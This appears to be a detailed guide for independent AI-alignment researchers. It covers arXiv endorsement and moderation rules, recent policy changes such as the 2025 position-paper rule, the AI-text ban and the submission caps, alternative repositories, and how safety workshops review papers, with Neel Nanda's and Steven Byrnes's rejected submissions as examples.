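Nothing formally changed for the people in the fourth row. Independent researchers with no institutional address and no papers needed an endorser in 2025 and still need one. The change disadvantaged newcomers at universities and independent researchers who still had a working address from an old university.

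The change may still have hurt outsiders indirectly, because thousands of newcomers who used to qualify automatically now need an endorsement, and endorsers have limited patience. But most of these newcomers have a supervisor or colleague whom they will presumably ask first. Nobody knows how much more competition independent researchers now face for endorsements from strangers.

### Four ways to find an endorser

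The easiest solution is a co-author who can already submit. Only the person submitting the paper needs an endorsement, so the other authors can be new to arXiv. This route suits a project like Rice and Manheim's 2022 preprint, since Manheim had been publishing on arXiv for years. But as the table shows, it solves the problem for only one paper, and an independent researcher who writes the next one alone will still need to find an endorser. They could avoid this by getting endorsed and submitting the joint paper themselves, with the co-author as endorser if eligible.

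Having a co-author upload the paper is honest only if they contributed to the research. Offering a stranger authorship in return for uploading it would misstate who did the work. It is also unnecessary, because an eligible stranger can endorse the author without becoming a co-author.

A mentor is the next best choice. arXiv recommends asking somebody who knows the author personally and knows the subject, as a research mentor does. Cunningham and Arditi both had mentors through MATS. But fellowships are selective, and many of the people who most need an endorsement have not got into one. They may know an arXiv author from a reading group, a hackathon or an old job. Forum users can also ask somebody who left a detailed comment on the original post. The commenter has already read the work and seen how the author responds to criticism, which is more than arXiv requires of an endorser.

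Without any such contact, the author can write to somebody whose work the paper extends, as arXiv recommends. This suits the bracket experiment because a researcher who has published on switching off attention heads could tell from the abstract and a chart or two whether the paper belongs in the field. The email should briefly say what the paper found and how it uses the recipient's work, with the draft and the endorsement request attached. A doctoral student with three recent papers is probably a better choice than the most famous researcher in the reference list, because the student's endorsement counts the same and the student very likely gets less email.

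Even a good request may get no answer. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in five succeeds. The author will need five emails on average, and will still have about a one-in-three chance of no endorsement after five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Waiting a week after each email to avoid pestering people means five emails take over a month, while an author with a willing mentor can get endorsed the same afternoon.

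Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, has made it easier for strangers to seek endorsement by publishing conditions for it. Monperrus gets many requests, and the number has grown since generative AI became common. Applicants must send a link to a LinkedIn profile with the site's identity check completed, a full draft of the paper, and the subject area they want. Monperrus skims the draft and runs it through an AI review that checks for basic soundness, clarity, and fit with the subject. Monperrus endorses only applicants who pass all three steps.

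These conditions are stricter than arXiv's own, since arXiv doesn't ask endorsers to judge soundness or to require a LinkedIn account. They would exclude a pseudonymous author like nostalgebraist, who introduced the logit lens, unless that author were willing to give the endorser a legal name. An author who wants to keep the draft away from AI tools would need to ask somebody else. But applicants don't need to know Monperrus, even through someone else, and they can tell in advance what to send. If a few hundred endorsers published similar conditions, outsiders would have much less reason to complain.

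The last resort is a public appeal. People post on Reddit, LinkedIn and machine-learning forums asking for someone to endorse them for cs.LG or cs.AI, and some include their endorsement code. This is probably the weakest approach, because readers don't know the author and often can't see the paper, so an endorser who follows arXiv's instructions has no basis for saying yes. Publishing the endorsement code is also unwise, because an eligible reader who dislikes the paper could use it to vote no. An appeal is more likely to work if it links to the draft and the experiment's code, and appears where people in the field will see it, such as under the original LessWrong post.

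### A test of competence or of connections

arXiv's case for the rule rests on a rise in bad first submissions. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that fraudulent submissions were rising and that AI had generated a large fraction of them. The aim, Wijers said, was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. Ginsparg showed Singh data in which the share of papers that arXiv rejects, long low and stable, had climbed sharply since 2023. He attributed the surge mainly to new submitters. Some of them seem to have been sincere people whom a chatbot had over-encouraged, while others were padding their CVs with surveys that had no content.

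These claims are credible because Ginsparg and Wijers can see submissions that nobody else sees. The claims support a rule aimed at newcomers, but they don't show whether newcomers without an institution submit worse papers than newcomers with one. The January change mostly affected newcomers with an institution.

Another reason Ginsparg gave is that a quick look at a paper is no longer enough. Moderators could usually tell from the first lines when an author came from outside the field. He said that a generated paper can have a reasonable abstract and paragraphs, and that the problem appears only when somebody tries to follow the argument. Moderators who skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day can't do that for every paper. If the text no longer reveals much about its author, it makes sense to ask somebody who knows the author.

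The objection is that endorsement rewards connections as well as competence. A useful signal in Spence's sense has to take less effort for strong candidates, and endorsement partly meets this condition because a good draft is more likely to persuade a stranger. But a mediocre student with a friendly supervisor can get endorsed with almost no effort, while a capable outsider may spend weeks writing emails.

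arXiv's leaders don't really hide the social side of their system. Ginsparg describes arXiv's filter as closer to "career review" than to peer review, and says that the quick look depends on knowing the authors and their community. Sigurðsson likewise told CERN Courier that moderators often know the people involved. This probably works well for most papers, since most authors do belong to such a community. Independent alignment researchers belong to one too, but it lives largely on forums, and many physicists and computer scientists have never heard of it.

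After the rule changed in January, mindcrime commented on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that arXiv's reasons were good and the tradeoff was probably worthwhile, but that it was distressing that researchers who aren't "connected" would have a much harder time getting a first paper accepted. That worry is overstated for people with no institutional address, who already needed an endorser before the change. It applies more to the endorsement system as a whole than to the January change.

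*Open Letter* (2026), which an independent researcher published in April, goes much further. The researcher had written to arXiv on 11 January, ten days before the change, to argue that endorsement puts some groups at a disadvantage. When the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied, "we cannot make exceptions", and said it keeps no list of potential endorsers beyond what is on its site. The researcher calls this disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group, and cites a 1973 US law that binds organisations with federal funding.

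The letter shows that arXiv refused one request for help, but it gives only one side's account. It doesn't establish disproportionate harm, which would require comparing how often disabled applicants and other applicants fail to get an endorsement. The legal argument also relied on arXiv being part of Cornell University, which it left on 1 July 2026 to become an independent nonprofit.

The letter's practical proposal, which deserves more attention than its legal argument, is that arXiv provisionally accept an unendorsed paper and keep it frozen until someone at arXiv has looked at it. A competent author with no contacts could then get a paper considered without relying on strangers to answer email. But arXiv would have to check these papers itself, and endorsement exists partly to spare it that work. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv had almost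 9,000 support tickets in September 2026 alone. If anyone could submit a paper written with a chatbot, the queue of frozen papers could grow very quickly.

Total submissions to arXiv are a poor test of whether the January change worked. They rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to about 26,000 a year later and 40,363 in September 2026, so annual growth sped up from roughly 26% to 55% in the year that included the change. But the rule applies only to first-time authors, and Boboris notes that repositories are receiving more submissions per author. The rule may have kept out many poor papers while established authors used AI tools to write more.

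A better test would follow people who start a submission and receive an endorsement code, and measure how many are eventually endorsed and how long it takes. The rule is excluding competent people if most of those who give up later publish sound work elsewhere, but it is working as intended if most of them had AI-generated papers about new theories of the universe. arXiv is in the best position to collect these numbers but doesn't seem to have published them.

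## What does arXiv turn away after endorsement?

An endorsement lets an author submit a paper, but arXiv can still refuse it. Moderators look at each paper before it goes public and can let it through, hold it for further checks, move it to another subject class or decline it.

### What moderators look for

*Submission Guidelines* gives arXiv's standard as "topical and refereeable scientific contributions". A refereeable paper is one that a referee could sensibly review, whether or not anyone has.

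arXiv refuses many submissions because of the type of document. *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research, course projects, workshop summaries, undergraduate research and "very short work" among the types that arXiv typically doesn't accept. Many posts on alignment forums are of these types. For example, some of the best-known posts on the Alignment Forum are research agendas, which are proposals for future research. Theses, lecture notes and book chapters are acceptable, so a document can be long or introductory and still qualify.

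Moderators also expect proper sections and references and a reasonably neutral tone, and they may decline a paper that they think lacks originality or significance. Their power to decline papers on those last two grounds has become more important as submissions have grown. Gault (2026) reported in October that arXiv was complaining of "thin papers of narrow scope". The bracket experiment is on topic and clearly research, but it concerns one component of one small model, and a strict moderator might call it thin. Repeating it on several models would make the finding more convincing and probably help the paper pass moderation.

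New authors get a closer look because arXiv relies on track records. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that an established author whose earlier papers caused no problems can usually expect the next one to pass. This is a sensible use of moderators' limited time. Suppose one in five papers from newcomers deserves refusal, but only one in 50 from established authors. A moderator with time to read ten papers properly would find about two bad ones among newcomers' papers, and usually none among the others. But competent newcomers are more likely to have their papers delayed or wrongly refused. arXiv also warns authors to expect more scrutiny after it has delayed or declined one of their papers, so a careless first submission can make it harder to get the second accepted.

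### Holds, reclassification and appeals

A paper "on hold" is waiting for further checks, and the cause may be trivial. *Why is my submission on Hold?* mentions broken references, PDFs from which text can't be copied, and line numbers. The NeurIPS template prints line numbers on papers under review, so uploading the version submitted for review unchanged may cause a hold. The paper may also be in the wrong category or outside arXiv's scope. Sigurðsson says some held papers are "completely deranged rubbish".

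According to *Why is my submission on Hold?*, most holds end within 48 hours. Authors should now allow much longer. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that Gault quoted in October 2026 that good papers can wait "days or weeks" because moderators spend so much time on bad ones. Deleting and resubmitting a paper only adds to the delay, according to *Submission Status*. A held paper doesn't expire, and arXiv will email the author if something needs fixing.

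Moderators can also accept a paper but move it to a different subject class, even if a good journal has accepted it. In a guest post on a mathematics blog, Helbig (2022) described a paper that *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, a leading astronomy journal, had accepted. arXiv kept it out of the astrophysics category and put it in one that Helbig considered inappropriate. Moderators might similarly move an alignment paper from machine learning (cs.LG) to computers and society (cs.CY). The paper would be just as easy to cite, but the daily announcement would reach different people.

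Authors can appeal if arXiv reclassifies or refuses their paper. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, they should write through arXiv's support portal, describe the research in detail, explain why it suits the category, and attach a PDF if the paper was refused. Most appeals take up to two weeks. arXiv gives no detailed feedback, and if the appeal fails, the author can't appeal again. The chair of the subject section may look into procedural problems but is very unlikely to overrule a moderator on content. arXiv won't consider appeals for some papers until a conventional journal has accepted them.

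If an author wins a classification appeal after the paper is public, arXiv changes the paper's category but doesn't announce it to the new category's readers, so the subject class is worth choosing carefully at the start.

### Neel Nanda's grokking post

In August 2022 Nanda published a long forum post on grokking, a puzzling behaviour of some small neural networks. A network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then, after much more training, fairly suddenly gets the new ones right.

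Nanda studied a network that had learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. He worked out how the network did it. It represented each number as an angle and combined the angles of *a* and *b* with standard trigonometric identities, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*),

where *w* is one of a few frequencies that the network had settled on. It then favoured the answer *c* for which cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), added up over those frequencies, was largest. That happens when *c* equals *a* + *b* on the 113-hour clock.

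Nanda's post makes a precise claim about a network that anyone can retrain, so it is about as easy to referee as forum research gets. Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, which declined it as a type of content it didn't accept, "Blog post".

Other researchers in the forum discussion mostly blamed the formatting. One commenter pointed out that the post already had an introduction and a list of contributions. Another had heard that Dietterich, then an arXiv moderator, liked the content. A third had made a Word document look like a LaTeX paper and had no trouble getting it accepted. But Nanda then had the post properly typeset in LaTeX, and arXiv refused that version too, this time without giving a reason.

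The second refusal suggests that layout was only part of the problem. The text may still have read like a blog post, or the first refusal may have made the moderators more careful. Nanda gave up for the time being and wrote that he took the experience as evidence that putting posts on arXiv isn't easy.

Nanda and four co-authors then rewrote the research as a paper, "Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability". arXiv posted it in January 2023, and ICLR accepted it for that year's main track. The paper follows the network through training and shows that the trigonometric method develops gradually, well before the sudden improvement on new examples. When Nanda discussed it on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he was still working independently and was about to join DeepMind.

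arXiv twice refused research whose central finding soon passed a much harder review. The rewriting probably mattered most, but the paper also had new co-authors, including a Berkeley professor, and nobody outside arXiv can tell how much that helped.

### Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, who studies what neuroscience implies for AI safety, had a harder case to make. His series "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is about how people could keep control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as broadly capable as a person, if it learned roughly the way a human brain does. It draws on neuroscience, machine learning and philosophy, and is mostly argument and explanation.

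Byrnes hired someone to convert the posts into a single PDF and submitted it to arXiv, which refused it without explanation. Byrnes was reluctant to guess why but listed some possible reasons. The document had one column and wasn't in LaTeX. It had a casual tone and some funny pictures. It also had little mathematics and was "interdisciplinary in a weird way". Byrnes put it on OSF, a general research repository, and seemed content with that.

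A casual tone is a plausible reason, since arXiv asks for professional language, but it would have been easy to fix. The content would have been harder to change without turning the series into something else. If the series were submitted to a computer science category today, a moderator might well treat it as a review article or a position paper, which would be enough to decline it.

One commenter in the same discussion claimed that arXiv's moderators "especially hate" independent researchers without doctorates. But Manheim had posted papers without an affiliation and had no trouble, even with one he later called poorly researched. He guessed that any alignment post with more than about 100 votes on LessWrong would probably get through, which looks too optimistic given that arXiv refused Nanda's widely admired post. These are a handful of anecdotes, and determining whether moderators are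 biased would require refusal rates for authors with and without institutions.

### The October 2025 rule for reviews and position papers

On 31 October 2025 arXiv tightened its practice in computer science. According to its notice, *Attention Authors*, arXiv will consider review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers (which argue for a view) only after they have passed peer review and been accepted by a journal or conference. Authors must send proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that arXiv would probably reject papers submitted without it.

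According to the notice, which dw64 (2025) posted on Hacker News, workshop review generally isn't rigorous enough to count. An independent researcher could get an argumentative paper into a NeurIPS workshop and still be unable to put it on arXiv. The bracket experiment is an ordinary research article, so it needs no prior acceptance.

arXiv described this as a change in practice and not in policy. Its list of accepted types had never included reviews or position papers, and moderators had let in the good ones at their discretion. They stopped doing so because of a flood of such papers, many of them written with AI.

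Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, checked that reasoning with two methods for detecting generated text. Reviews did contain a higher proportion of generated papers than other research did. But there are far more ordinary research papers, and the estimated number of generated ones among them was almost six times as high. The rule therefore doesn't affect most generated papers. It may still save moderators a lot of work, because they don't have to judge a type of paper that a chatbot can produce without any experiment. Generated papers aren't necessarily worthless, so counts like these can't show how many bad papers the rule keeps out.

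Antoniak also estimated that the rule could cut the number of papers in the computers and society section by 50%. Hendrycks had recommended that section for conceptual alignment work, and Rice and Manheim filed their paper on highly reliable AI designs there. Conceptual alignment researchers work mainly by argument, asking, for instance, whether an AI system trained to behave well would keep doing so when unobserved, or whether a proposed safety method could work even in principle. Much of this work is more careful than the opinion pieces arXiv wants to keep out, but a moderator who only glances at the abstract may not see the difference.

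Research papers also contain arguments, so an author has to ask what would be left without the recommendations. "Switching off this component stops the model closing brackets" is a result that a referee can check. "AI companies should map their models' components before release" is a position, even if the author supports it with the bracket result. A theoretical paper still counts as research if it proves something or defines a model whose consequences others can work out.

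Some of the papers from the forums would be borderline cases. The Goodhart paper by Manheim and Garrabrant has definitions and a worked statistical model, so it would probably still pass as research. The paper by Rice and Manheim mainly sets out and assesses other people's arguments for one line of safety research, so a moderator today would quite likely ask for proof of peer review.

Moderators often read little more than the title and abstract, so an author with a real theoretical result should state it there. An abstract that begins "We argue that the field should" can lead the moderator to classify the paper as opinion. Adding a token experiment to an essay is a worse idea, since the moderator may read further and find that the conclusion doesn't depend on the experiment.

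### Position-paper tracks

ICML introduced a position-paper track in 2024, and NeurIPS added one in 2025. Acceptance by either track should satisfy arXiv's rule, because the conferences peer-review these papers.

The NeurIPS position paper track was much more selective than the main track in 2025. In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) reported 657 submissions. They rejected 140 without review, for reasons such as an argument that was hard to follow, incorrect formatting or a title that didn't convey the position. After withdrawals and some reconsideration, 496 papers remained. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of these, or about 8%, compared with about 25% in the main track.

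The low rate was partly deliberate, because the organisers wanted to give a few papers a lot of publicity. They told authors that they had rejected some excellent papers, and they recommended that future tracks aim for a higher rate. A rejection in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that a paper was bad.

Engelhardt and Gorman also turned away many "semi-technical" papers, which presented a method with benchmark results and argued that the field should adopt it. They suggested sending such papers to the technical track or a workshop. An alignment author who combines a small experiment with a large recommendation could easily write a paper like this. It may be better to write two papers, posting the experiment directly to arXiv and submitting the argument to a position track.

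The argument's author will have to wait for a decision. The NeurIPS track closed to submissions in May 2025, and the organisers missed their timetable for decisions because they had too few reviewers. Until then, the author can publish the argument on a forum or in another repository, if the conference's anonymity rules allow it.

### A year's ban for unchecked AI text

In May 2026 Dietterich announced a penalty for authors who don't check what a language model has written for them. 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban them for a year if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" of this. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to revise a summary. Dietterich argued that if the authors didn't check such things, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

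Accounts differ on what happens after the year's suspension. Ars Technica (2026) described a permanent requirement that the author's later papers pass peer review before going on arXiv. In July, Sigurðsson described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). A suspended author can ask for reinstatement, and "in a number of cases" arXiv will ask for work that a reputable journal or conference has peer-reviewed. After three such papers, it typically lifts the restriction. Sigurðsson's account is later and more detailed, so it is probably the better guide to what arXiv does.

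Even the milder version would be hard on an independent researcher. If arXiv applies the same rule to workshops here as it does for position papers, three workshop acceptances wouldn't count towards reinstatement. The researcher would need three conference or journal papers, which could take years.

arXiv permits authors to use AI, provided they report any significant use and take responsibility for the result. The ban is for carelessness. It can also reach people who never touched the chatbot, because arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. Anyone who puts their name on a joint paper should open every reference before a colleague uploads it.

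Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. arXiv uses a detection algorithm and complaints from readers to find suspect papers. These methods will catch invented references more easily than a fluent paper about an experiment that nobody ran. The ban therefore removes the most careless offenders, and it will probably catch fewer people as models make fewer obvious mistakes.

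### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at once. Moderators could already slow down individual authors at their discretion, but Boboris announced these limits for everyone as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools.

The reason is the volume of submissions. Monthly submissions doubled in the eight years after September 2016, when there were 9,869, and nearly doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions in artificial intelligence (cs.AI) grew more than sixfold over those last two years. Dietterich blamed a fairly small group of authors for sending many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

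Rejected papers count towards the limit, since moderators have to read them too. A paper that the author withdraws before it goes public doesn't count. If the limit had existed in 2022 and Nanda's two rejections had come in the same month, he would have had to wait until the next month to try again.

Few independent researchers will write more than two papers in a month, but the limit can still affect them when someone else uploads their work, because it applies to the uploader. Suppose a mentor supervises five newcomers who all finish papers just before the same conference deadline. Before the limit, the mentor could have uploaded all five. Now the mentor can upload only two that month, so at least three of the newcomers will need their own endorsements or another eligible co-author.

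The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argues that the limit punishes the wrong people, because a paper mill, a business that sells fake papers, can rotate the names of its submitters, while an honest laboratory with three finished papers has to wait. Avasthi would prefer arXiv to use software to check whether a paper's claims match its data and code, and to speed up papers that supply both. This would suit independent researchers, because anybody can publish a notebook without connections. But arXiv could introduce a crude limit immediately, whereas it would have to build and maintain the software, and Sigurðsson says such tools go out of date quickly as AI improves and authors adapt.

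Total submissions didn't fall in the first month of arXiv's author cap. arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record and 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had grown by an average of about 3.7% a month over the previous year, so growth shows no sign of slowing yet. However, one month is too short to judge the policy, and the total might have been higher without it. The number of very prolific submitters and the time papers spend on hold would be more informative measures.

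### Other places to put a paper

An author whose paper arXiv refuses can still post a permanent, citable version elsewhere. Most repositories assign a DOI, an identifier that keeps working if the web address changes. After the October 2025 rule, Stanford Digital Repository invited the university's computer scientists to deposit their reviews and position papers there. Independent researchers, who have no university repository, can get a free DOI from OSF or Zenodo.

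| Repository | Screening | Permanence | Indexing | Standing with readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSF | Light, with no peer review | DOI; a withdrawn preprint leaves a public notice | Google Scholar | Familiar in psychology and social science, less so in machine learning |
| Zenodo | Very little before publication | DOI for each version; CERN runs the site | DOI databases, but Google Scholar coverage is patchy | Known mainly for data and code |
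| PhilArchive | Editors check that the work is philosophy of a professional standard | Stable link | PhilPapers and Google Scholar | Familiar to philosophers |
| OpenReview | Depends on the conference or workshop | Stable page, often with public reviews | Google Scholar | Very familiar in machine learning |

OSF also hosts specialised services with their own moderators. One, SocArXiv, covers the social sciences, law and education, and might suit a paper on AI governance. Its *Moderation Policy* (2025) requires work to be scholarly and in scope, with correctly identified authors who have the legal right to share it. Moderators don't verify copyright or review the quality of the research, and they rarely approve withdrawals.

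PhilArchive is a good choice for a philosophical argument, such as one about what it means for an AI system to have goals. Zenodo suits the code and data from the bracket experiment, even if the paper is on arXiv.

Unlike the others, OpenReview is where conferences and workshops run their reviewing. A workshop paper there may appear with the workshop's name, the decision and sometimes the reviews, which gives a reader more information than an arXiv page does. It helps independent researchers to register early, since OpenReview can take up to two weeks to approve an account without an institutional email address.

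None of these has arXiv's standing among machine-learning researchers, who check its new papers every day. This hardly matters to an author who mainly wants a stable reference, but it matters more to one who hopes to be discovered by strangers.

### What an arXiv listing certifies

An arXiv listing shows that arXiv accepted the submitter as a contributor to the field, and that someone who knows the subject looked at the paper at least briefly and didn't reject it. It also establishes the date of the text.

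An arXiv listing doesn't show that a paper's experiment works or that its result is new. Work without a listing may still be good, and Nanda's analysis was no less correct during the months when arXiv refused to list it.

Position papers and reviews that first appeared in arXiv's computer science section after October 2025 should already have passed peer review elsewhere. An arXiv listing is therefore better evidence of quality for these papers than for papers reporting experiments. Older position papers on arXiv may never have been peer reviewed.

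## How do safety workshops choose their papers?

Volunteers who work on the topic review the submissions, and the workshop's organisers then choose which papers to accept. The host conference sets the deadline for decisions and some rules on conflicts of interest, but mostly lets the organisers decide what a good paper is. An author therefore learns most about a workshop's criteria from its call for papers.

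### From the call to the poster

Suppose the bracket experiment had been ready in the summer of 2025. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited papers on 13 July for its meeting at NeurIPS that December. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations a network performs, so an experiment on the component that closes brackets would clearly be on topic.

Nanda, who signed the call on the organisers' behalf, asked authors to argue convincingly that their papers furthered the field by helping researchers understand networks from their internal states. A sound experiment could fail this test. The bracket paper would have to explain why it matters which part of one small model closes brackets, perhaps by showing that the same method also finds the part that closes quotation marks.

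Short papers could have up to four pages, which is enough for one result with a good control. Long papers could have up to nine, the same limit as the NeurIPS main track. The organisers welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS, so authors could submit those almost unchanged.

Submissions opened on OpenReview on 5 August and closed on 22 August. An independent researcher who registered only when submissions opened might have had three days left to submit after OpenReview's two-week account check.

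The organisers asked anyone who had written at least one mechanistic interpretability paper to volunteer as a reviewer, so the bracket paper's reviewers might have included a doctoral student, a company researcher and an independent researcher who had published once. On OpenReview, reviewers typically write comments, score the paper and rate their own confidence. The organisers then compare the reviews and decide which papers to accept. They don't have to follow the average score, and they also have to consider how many posters fit in the room.

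A workshop's criteria can change which papers it accepts. The Open Finance Lab, which ran a workshop on another topic in 2025, told authors that reviewers would judge technical contribution, originality, relevance and clarity. A careful replication would score badly on originality there, but its author could still have argued to the interpretability workshop's organisers that it furthered the field.

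NeurIPS required all its workshops to send decisions by 22 September 2025, a month after this workshop's deadline. That day, the blog post *Mechinterp Spotlight* (2025) announced a spotlight acceptance for a paper the blogger wrote with Jeremias Ferrao, Matthijs van der Lende and Clement Neo. Organisers use that label for papers they want to draw attention to, often with a short talk. A few other papers get full talks, called orals, and most accepted papers get only a poster.

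On 6 September the organisers corrected the workshop's date to Sunday, 7 December. They had previously announced a different day, which they thought NeurIPS had confirmed.

A poster is a large printed summary of the paper. The author stands next to it for an hour or two and explains the work to whoever stops. More than 600 people attended the workshop, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the next one. Even if only one in 50 had stopped at the bracket poster, its author would have talked to a dozen people in the field.

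ICLR is stricter than NeurIPS about public access to workshop papers. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, told organisers to make every accepted paper public on OpenReview by 1 March 2026.

### Which workshops run, and what they take

The conferences reject most proposed workshops, so an author can't count on finding the same one every year. NeurIPS accepted 22% of the valid proposals for 2026. ICLR (2026) accepted 40 of 135, or 30%. ICML accepted 44 of 247, or 18%, according to *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026). Neu and Paquette, the two workshop chairs, made the whole selection themselves. They thought all of the about 70 proposals on their shortlist would have made great workshops, and they admit that their final cuts partly reflected personal taste.

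ICML warned workshop organisers that the topic "AI Safety" would probably not make a proposal stand out and recommended something narrower. This helps explain why safety papers are spread across workshops on interpretability, governance, agents and evaluation. Authors looking for a workshop should therefore search by method as well as by the word "safety".

Workshops also move between conferences. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop met at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML again in 2026, and it isn't on the NeurIPS list for December 2026. The AI4GOOD workshop ran at ICML in July 2026 and is on that NeurIPS list, in Paris. An author who misses one deadline can often find a suitable workshop at another conference a few months later.

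Five recent calls show how much the requirements vary. The details of the AI4GOOD workshop come from its own *Trustworthy AI for Good*, and those of the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop come from its *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). The entry for Pluralistic Alignment, a workshop on aligning AI with people whose values differ, relies on a third-party list of events, the *Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker*. The AI for Peace Workshop covers military and security uses of AI, and its organisers followed ICLR's 2026 rules.

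| Workshop | Pages | What the organisers wanted | Overlap with other venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, NeurIPS 2025 | Up to 4 or up to 9 | A convincing case that the paper furthers the field | Papers under review at NeurIPS welcome |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML 2026 | | Methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory, at any stage | Non-archival; papers accepted at ICML or under review at NeurIPS welcome |
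| AI4GOOD workshop, ICML 2026 | 2 to 8 | Trustworthy models, social benefit, public institutions, cooperation between AI systems | Non-archival; papers submitted or published elsewhere welcome |
| Pluralistic Alignment, ICML 2026 | 4 to 8 | Academic and policy papers, position papers, work in progress | Non-archival |
| AI for Peace Workshop, ICLR 2026 rules | | Empirical, historical and comparative studies; research that helps peace-building | |

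Some workshops accept policy research without experiments. *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, by Soder and Wei, describes their ICML 2026 workshop as covering analysis and tools for governing AI, such as evaluations, safeguards and access controls. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists six papers from its governance team at the workshop. One argues that states may lose the option to govern AI if they delay, and another examines how far training a model across many separate sites would undermine controls on computing power. An independent researcher with a policy argument could submit to the same workshop, but arXiv doesn't count workshop review when deciding whether to accept a position paper.

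None of the workshops in the table seems to have published how many papers it received and accepted. The figures do exist, since Zamzmi and colleagues require the organisers of a returning NeurIPS workshop to state them in the new proposal. ICLR puts its successful workshop proposals on OpenReview, which is a good place to look. Acceptance rates for workshop proposals are no substitute, because a workshop chosen over four others may still accept most of its papers.

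AI4GOOD thanked 237 reviewers, which gives a rough idea of how many submissions it could handle. If every paper got three reviews and every reviewer took three papers, as NeurIPS recommends, the workshop could have reviewed up to 237 submissions. Its organisers also warned that they might reject some papers without review because they had too few reviewers, and that such a rejection was not a judgement of the work.

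Authors can't always republish a paper from a non-archival workshop. AI4GOOD's organisers point out that CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, treats a peer-reviewed workshop paper of more than four pages as already published, even if the workshop is non-archival. Someone submitting a vision paper might therefore choose the four-page version. Some workshops outside the three big machine-learning conferences publish proceedings. ACL's *BlackboxNLP 2025*, the call for an interpretability workshop run by language researchers, offered an archival option of up to eight pages for completed work. Authors who chose it could not then publish the work elsewhere.

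### How the reviewing differs from the main track

ICML requires at least one qualified author of each main-track submission to serve as a reviewer, so the reviewer pool is huge and its members vary in enthusiasm. Workshop reviewers mostly volunteer because they like the topic. A reviewer at an interpretability workshop is more likely than a main-track reviewer to know the earlier work on switching off attention heads, and to notice if the bracket paper has left it out.

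Authors, reviewers and organisers in a small field often know each other. Under the 2026 NeurIPS rules, workshop organisers must not assess submissions from their own organisation. They also can't submit to their own workshop, and neither can anyone who has a personal conflict of interest with them, such as a doctoral student. The NeurIPS main-track handbook counts co-authoring a research article in the last three years as a personal conflict. If workshops use the same definition, someone who recently wrote a paper with a mentor can't submit to a workshop that the mentor helps organise. This could rule out the most suitable workshop for people coming out of a fellowship, so it makes sense to check the list of organisers before formatting the paper.

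Workshop reviewers have less time than conference reviewers, but also a shorter reading load. Three four-page papers have 12 pages of main text, while three full-length NeurIPS papers have 27, plus appendices and checklists.

For authors, the main difference between workshop and main-track review is the rebuttal, the written answer to reviewers. Main-track authors can use it to correct a misunderstanding or report an extra experiment. Workshops usually skip it because a month is barely enough time to collect the reviews. If a reviewer of the bracket paper wonders what happens when another component is switched off and can't find the answer, the author gets no chance to supply it. The control experiment should therefore be where the reviewer can't miss it, preferably on the first page.

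Workshops make up for this by accepting less finished work. ICML wants workshop topics to lean towards new ideas and open problems. Araujo and colleagues encourage ICLR workshops to run a track for tiny or short papers, such as a test of a simple idea, a modest theoretical result, a follow-up experiment, or a new analysis of somebody else's paper. The bracket experiment suits that kind of track better than the main track. A replication also fits, which is useful to authors whose most careful work isn't novel.

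Researchers with a negative result have fewer places to submit it. Even when a call for papers invites work in progress, reviewers may still dislike a paper whose main finding is that something failed. A few workshops specialise in failures. One of them, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", will meet at NeurIPS in Sydney in December 2026, but this year's edition is about AI in biology. If the bracket experiment failed to find the same component in larger models, the researcher would probably need to present that result as evidence about how far such findings generalise.

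Workshops are generally less open to published papers than to papers under review. ICLR discourages workshops from being mainly a venue for papers already published at other conferences, and NeurIPS excludes such papers altogether. The interpretability workshop at ICML 2026, however, explicitly invited papers already accepted to ICML's main track. An author with a published paper therefore has to check the host conference's rule as well as the workshop's call for papers.

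Rules on AI use vary even more. ICLR bars AI-generated papers from the tiny and short paper tracks at its workshops, though authors may use AI for help if a human has done most of the writing and thinking. It also allows workshops where AI systems are the main authors or reviewers, provided the organisers explain which systems they permit and how humans will check the work. AI for Peace barred AI-generated papers entirely and required authors to disclose any use of a language model. The detailed AI rules in the NeurIPS workshop guidance mostly cover organisers' proposals.

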